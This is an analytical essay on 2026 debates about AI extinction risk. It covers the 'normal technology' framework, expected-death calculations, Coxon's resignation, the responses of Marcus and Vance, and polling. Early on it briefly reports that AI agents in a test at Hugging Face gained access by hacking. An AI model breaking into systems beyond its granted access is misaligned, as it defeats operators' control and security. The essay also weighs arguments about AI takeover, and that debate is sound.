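The achievements of 2026 are less direct evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view than they may appear. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they explain that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable, and that people who adopted their view because GPT-5 disappointed them may not have understood it. By the same reasoning, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis shouldn't lead anyone to abandon it, since such a proof is an advance in what AI can do and shows little about how quickly society will change.

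The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to reconcile with the pair's argument. It happened during a test, where they would expect bad behaviour to be found. But their argument is about the access that organisations choose to give a system, and these agents got their access by hacking. The pair planned to finish a book on their framework in late 2026, for publication the following year, and they will need to address this problem in it.

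Others have already decided that the framework has failed. The LessWrong essay *ai is not normal technology* suggests that *AI as Normal Technology* is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and the essay's author admits to being one of them. That may explain the framework's popularity, but it doesn't show that the framework is wrong.

### Eighty million expected deaths

Some people put extinction first even though they think it unlikely, and their reason is a simple multiplication. If the probability that AI kills everyone is p, and N people are alive, the expected number of deaths is

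p × N.

A 1% chance of killing all eight billion people gives an expected death toll of 80 million (0.01 × 8 billion), about as many people as died in the Second World War. This is an average over 99 chances in which nobody dies this way and one in which everybody does, so 80 million deaths is not itself a possible outcome. The figure also leaves out the people who would have been born later.

Measured by probability multiplied by deaths, a 1% chance of extinction is worse than something certain to kill a million people. The two would be equally bad if the chance of extinction were one in 8,000. Lost jobs and wrongful debts are harder to compare, because someone first has to decide how many of them are as bad as one death.

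Richards and colleagues compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is enough reason to believe in God. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, any probability above zero outweighs everything else, and there is no point in discussing the evidence. This is a fair objection to arguments that rely on infinite or astronomically large losses. It doesn't apply to the sum above, which uses a finite number of people and a probability of 1%, higher than the risk of fire that homeowners routinely insure against.

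They also doubt that AI researchers believe in the danger, since people who did would presumably stop all AI research. But a researcher may believe in it and still carry on because competitors would continue anyway, even if that may be a bad reason.

A harder problem is where the 1% comes from. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact from what they know about asteroids. Nobody has a record of past extinctions caused by AI or an accepted theory that predicts them, so Narayanan and Kapoor consider the estimates personal judgements that governments shouldn't use to justify costly restrictions.

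The estimates vary widely. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which specialists in AI risk gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. "Superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting ordinary events, gave 0.38%. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance above 10% within a decade, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

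| Estimate | Chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, by 2100 | 0.38% | 30 million |
| The example above | 1% | 80 million |
| AI risk specialists, by 2100 | 3% | 240 million |
| Hubinger, within a decade | More than 10% | More than 800 million |

Defenders of the calculation can reply that refusing to give a number doesn't avoid the problem. A government that ignores the risk acts as if the probability were very low, with no firm basis for that either. Even the lowest estimate in the table gives 30 million expected deaths. Swoboda and colleagues add that experts as eminent as Hinton and LeCun disagree so completely that at least one side must be fundamentally wrong. They take this as a reason for caution, because it suggests that people may not judge the risk well enough to rely on dealing with it as it arises.

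That reply works better for some precautions than for others, because what matters in choosing between them is how much each one lowers the risk. Suppose a government could spend $100 million on a current problem and be sure of saving 1,000 lives, or spend it on preventing extinction. The second choice saves more lives on average if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than

1,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = one in eight million.

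This sounds like an easy standard to meet, but nobody knows whether a particular project would meet it. Some might increase the danger, for instance by making AI more useful and so speeding up its development. Uncertainty about the probability is therefore a good argument for audits and other fairly cheap measures that would be worth having anyway, but a much weaker one for measures that would do great damage if the danger turned out to be small.

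### Coxon's resignation and the argument that followed

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and said he was leaving the industry. He wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives", and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, but he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also thought private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

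Hubinger replied that Coxon was right. He gave his estimate and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", though he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports that Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low, so critics who point out that today's chatbots are not about to kill anyone are not disagreeing with him.

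Many commentators suspected that the warnings of extinction were a sales technique. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argued that they also advertise how powerful the technology is. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, called extinction a story that the AI industry had imposed. The suspicion is understandable, because both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. But Coxon had just given up his job, and "we have no plan" doesn't obviously work as advertising. Even if the warnings are good for business, they could still be true.

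The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, accepted that Coxon was sincere. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he argues that Coxon was in a position to know such things as what his colleagues believed, but not how a war between people and machines would go. Marcus has never seen a convincing explanation of how a superintelligence that wanted to take over could kill everyone. He also thinks a decade of such warnings has mainly brought the companies more investment and power, which he considers dangerous in itself.

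His objection is strong against the prediction that nobody will be alive in 2030, since people live in many places and would fight back. It is weaker against a permanent loss of control, which would be an existential catastrophe even if most people survived. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. Such oppression could also become permanent.

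The American government dismissed the warnings. President Trump called the risks a hoax and said he was a sufficient guardrail, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Vice President JD Vance called the AI companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse", according to Sunil's *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (2026). At the end of the month, after a White House meeting with technology executives, Vance said that a takeover like that of Skynet, the computer system in the *Terminator* films, was "just not gonna happen". IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026) adds that he did worry about careless developers and about AI that helps hackers.

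Vance wanted to rely on competition and existing product liability law, and to add more rules only if these failed. This is sensible for recoverable harm, because people can learn from the first accident. It doesn't help with an accident that nobody can undo, so his policy is sound only if he is right to be confident that no such accident will happen.

Vance's position is also awkward for the people who argued in 2023 that extinction was a distraction. They hoped that politicians who stopped worrying about extinction would do more about present harms, but Vance dismissed extinction and then warned against a "massive new regulatory regime" of any kind. Senator Bernie Sanders, who took Coxon's warning seriously, has also called for AI safeguards and regulation, and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Two politicians are too few to establish a pattern, but the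 one who worried more about extinction also wanted more regulation.

Pinker returned to the argument in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), an essay that distinguishes "AI safety" from "AI doom".

### What the public thinks

Ordinary Americans seem less relaxed about AI than Vance. Polls have found for several years that more of them are worried than excited about it, and that more think it is developing too fast than too slowly. People in Asia and Latin America tend to be more enthusiastic than people in Europe and North America.

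Such answers need careful interpretation, because someone who is worried about AI may be thinking of losing a job, of fake videos or of extinction, and two people who both fear extinction may put the chance at one in ten and one in ten thousand.

Politicians can learn from a poll what voters will support, but not how likely extinction is, since most respondents know less about AI than the experts who disagree about it. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that voters who become more worried about catastrophe don't become less concerned about present harms. A politician who wanted to act on both would probably have voters' support, but would still have to decide how to divide money and staff between them.
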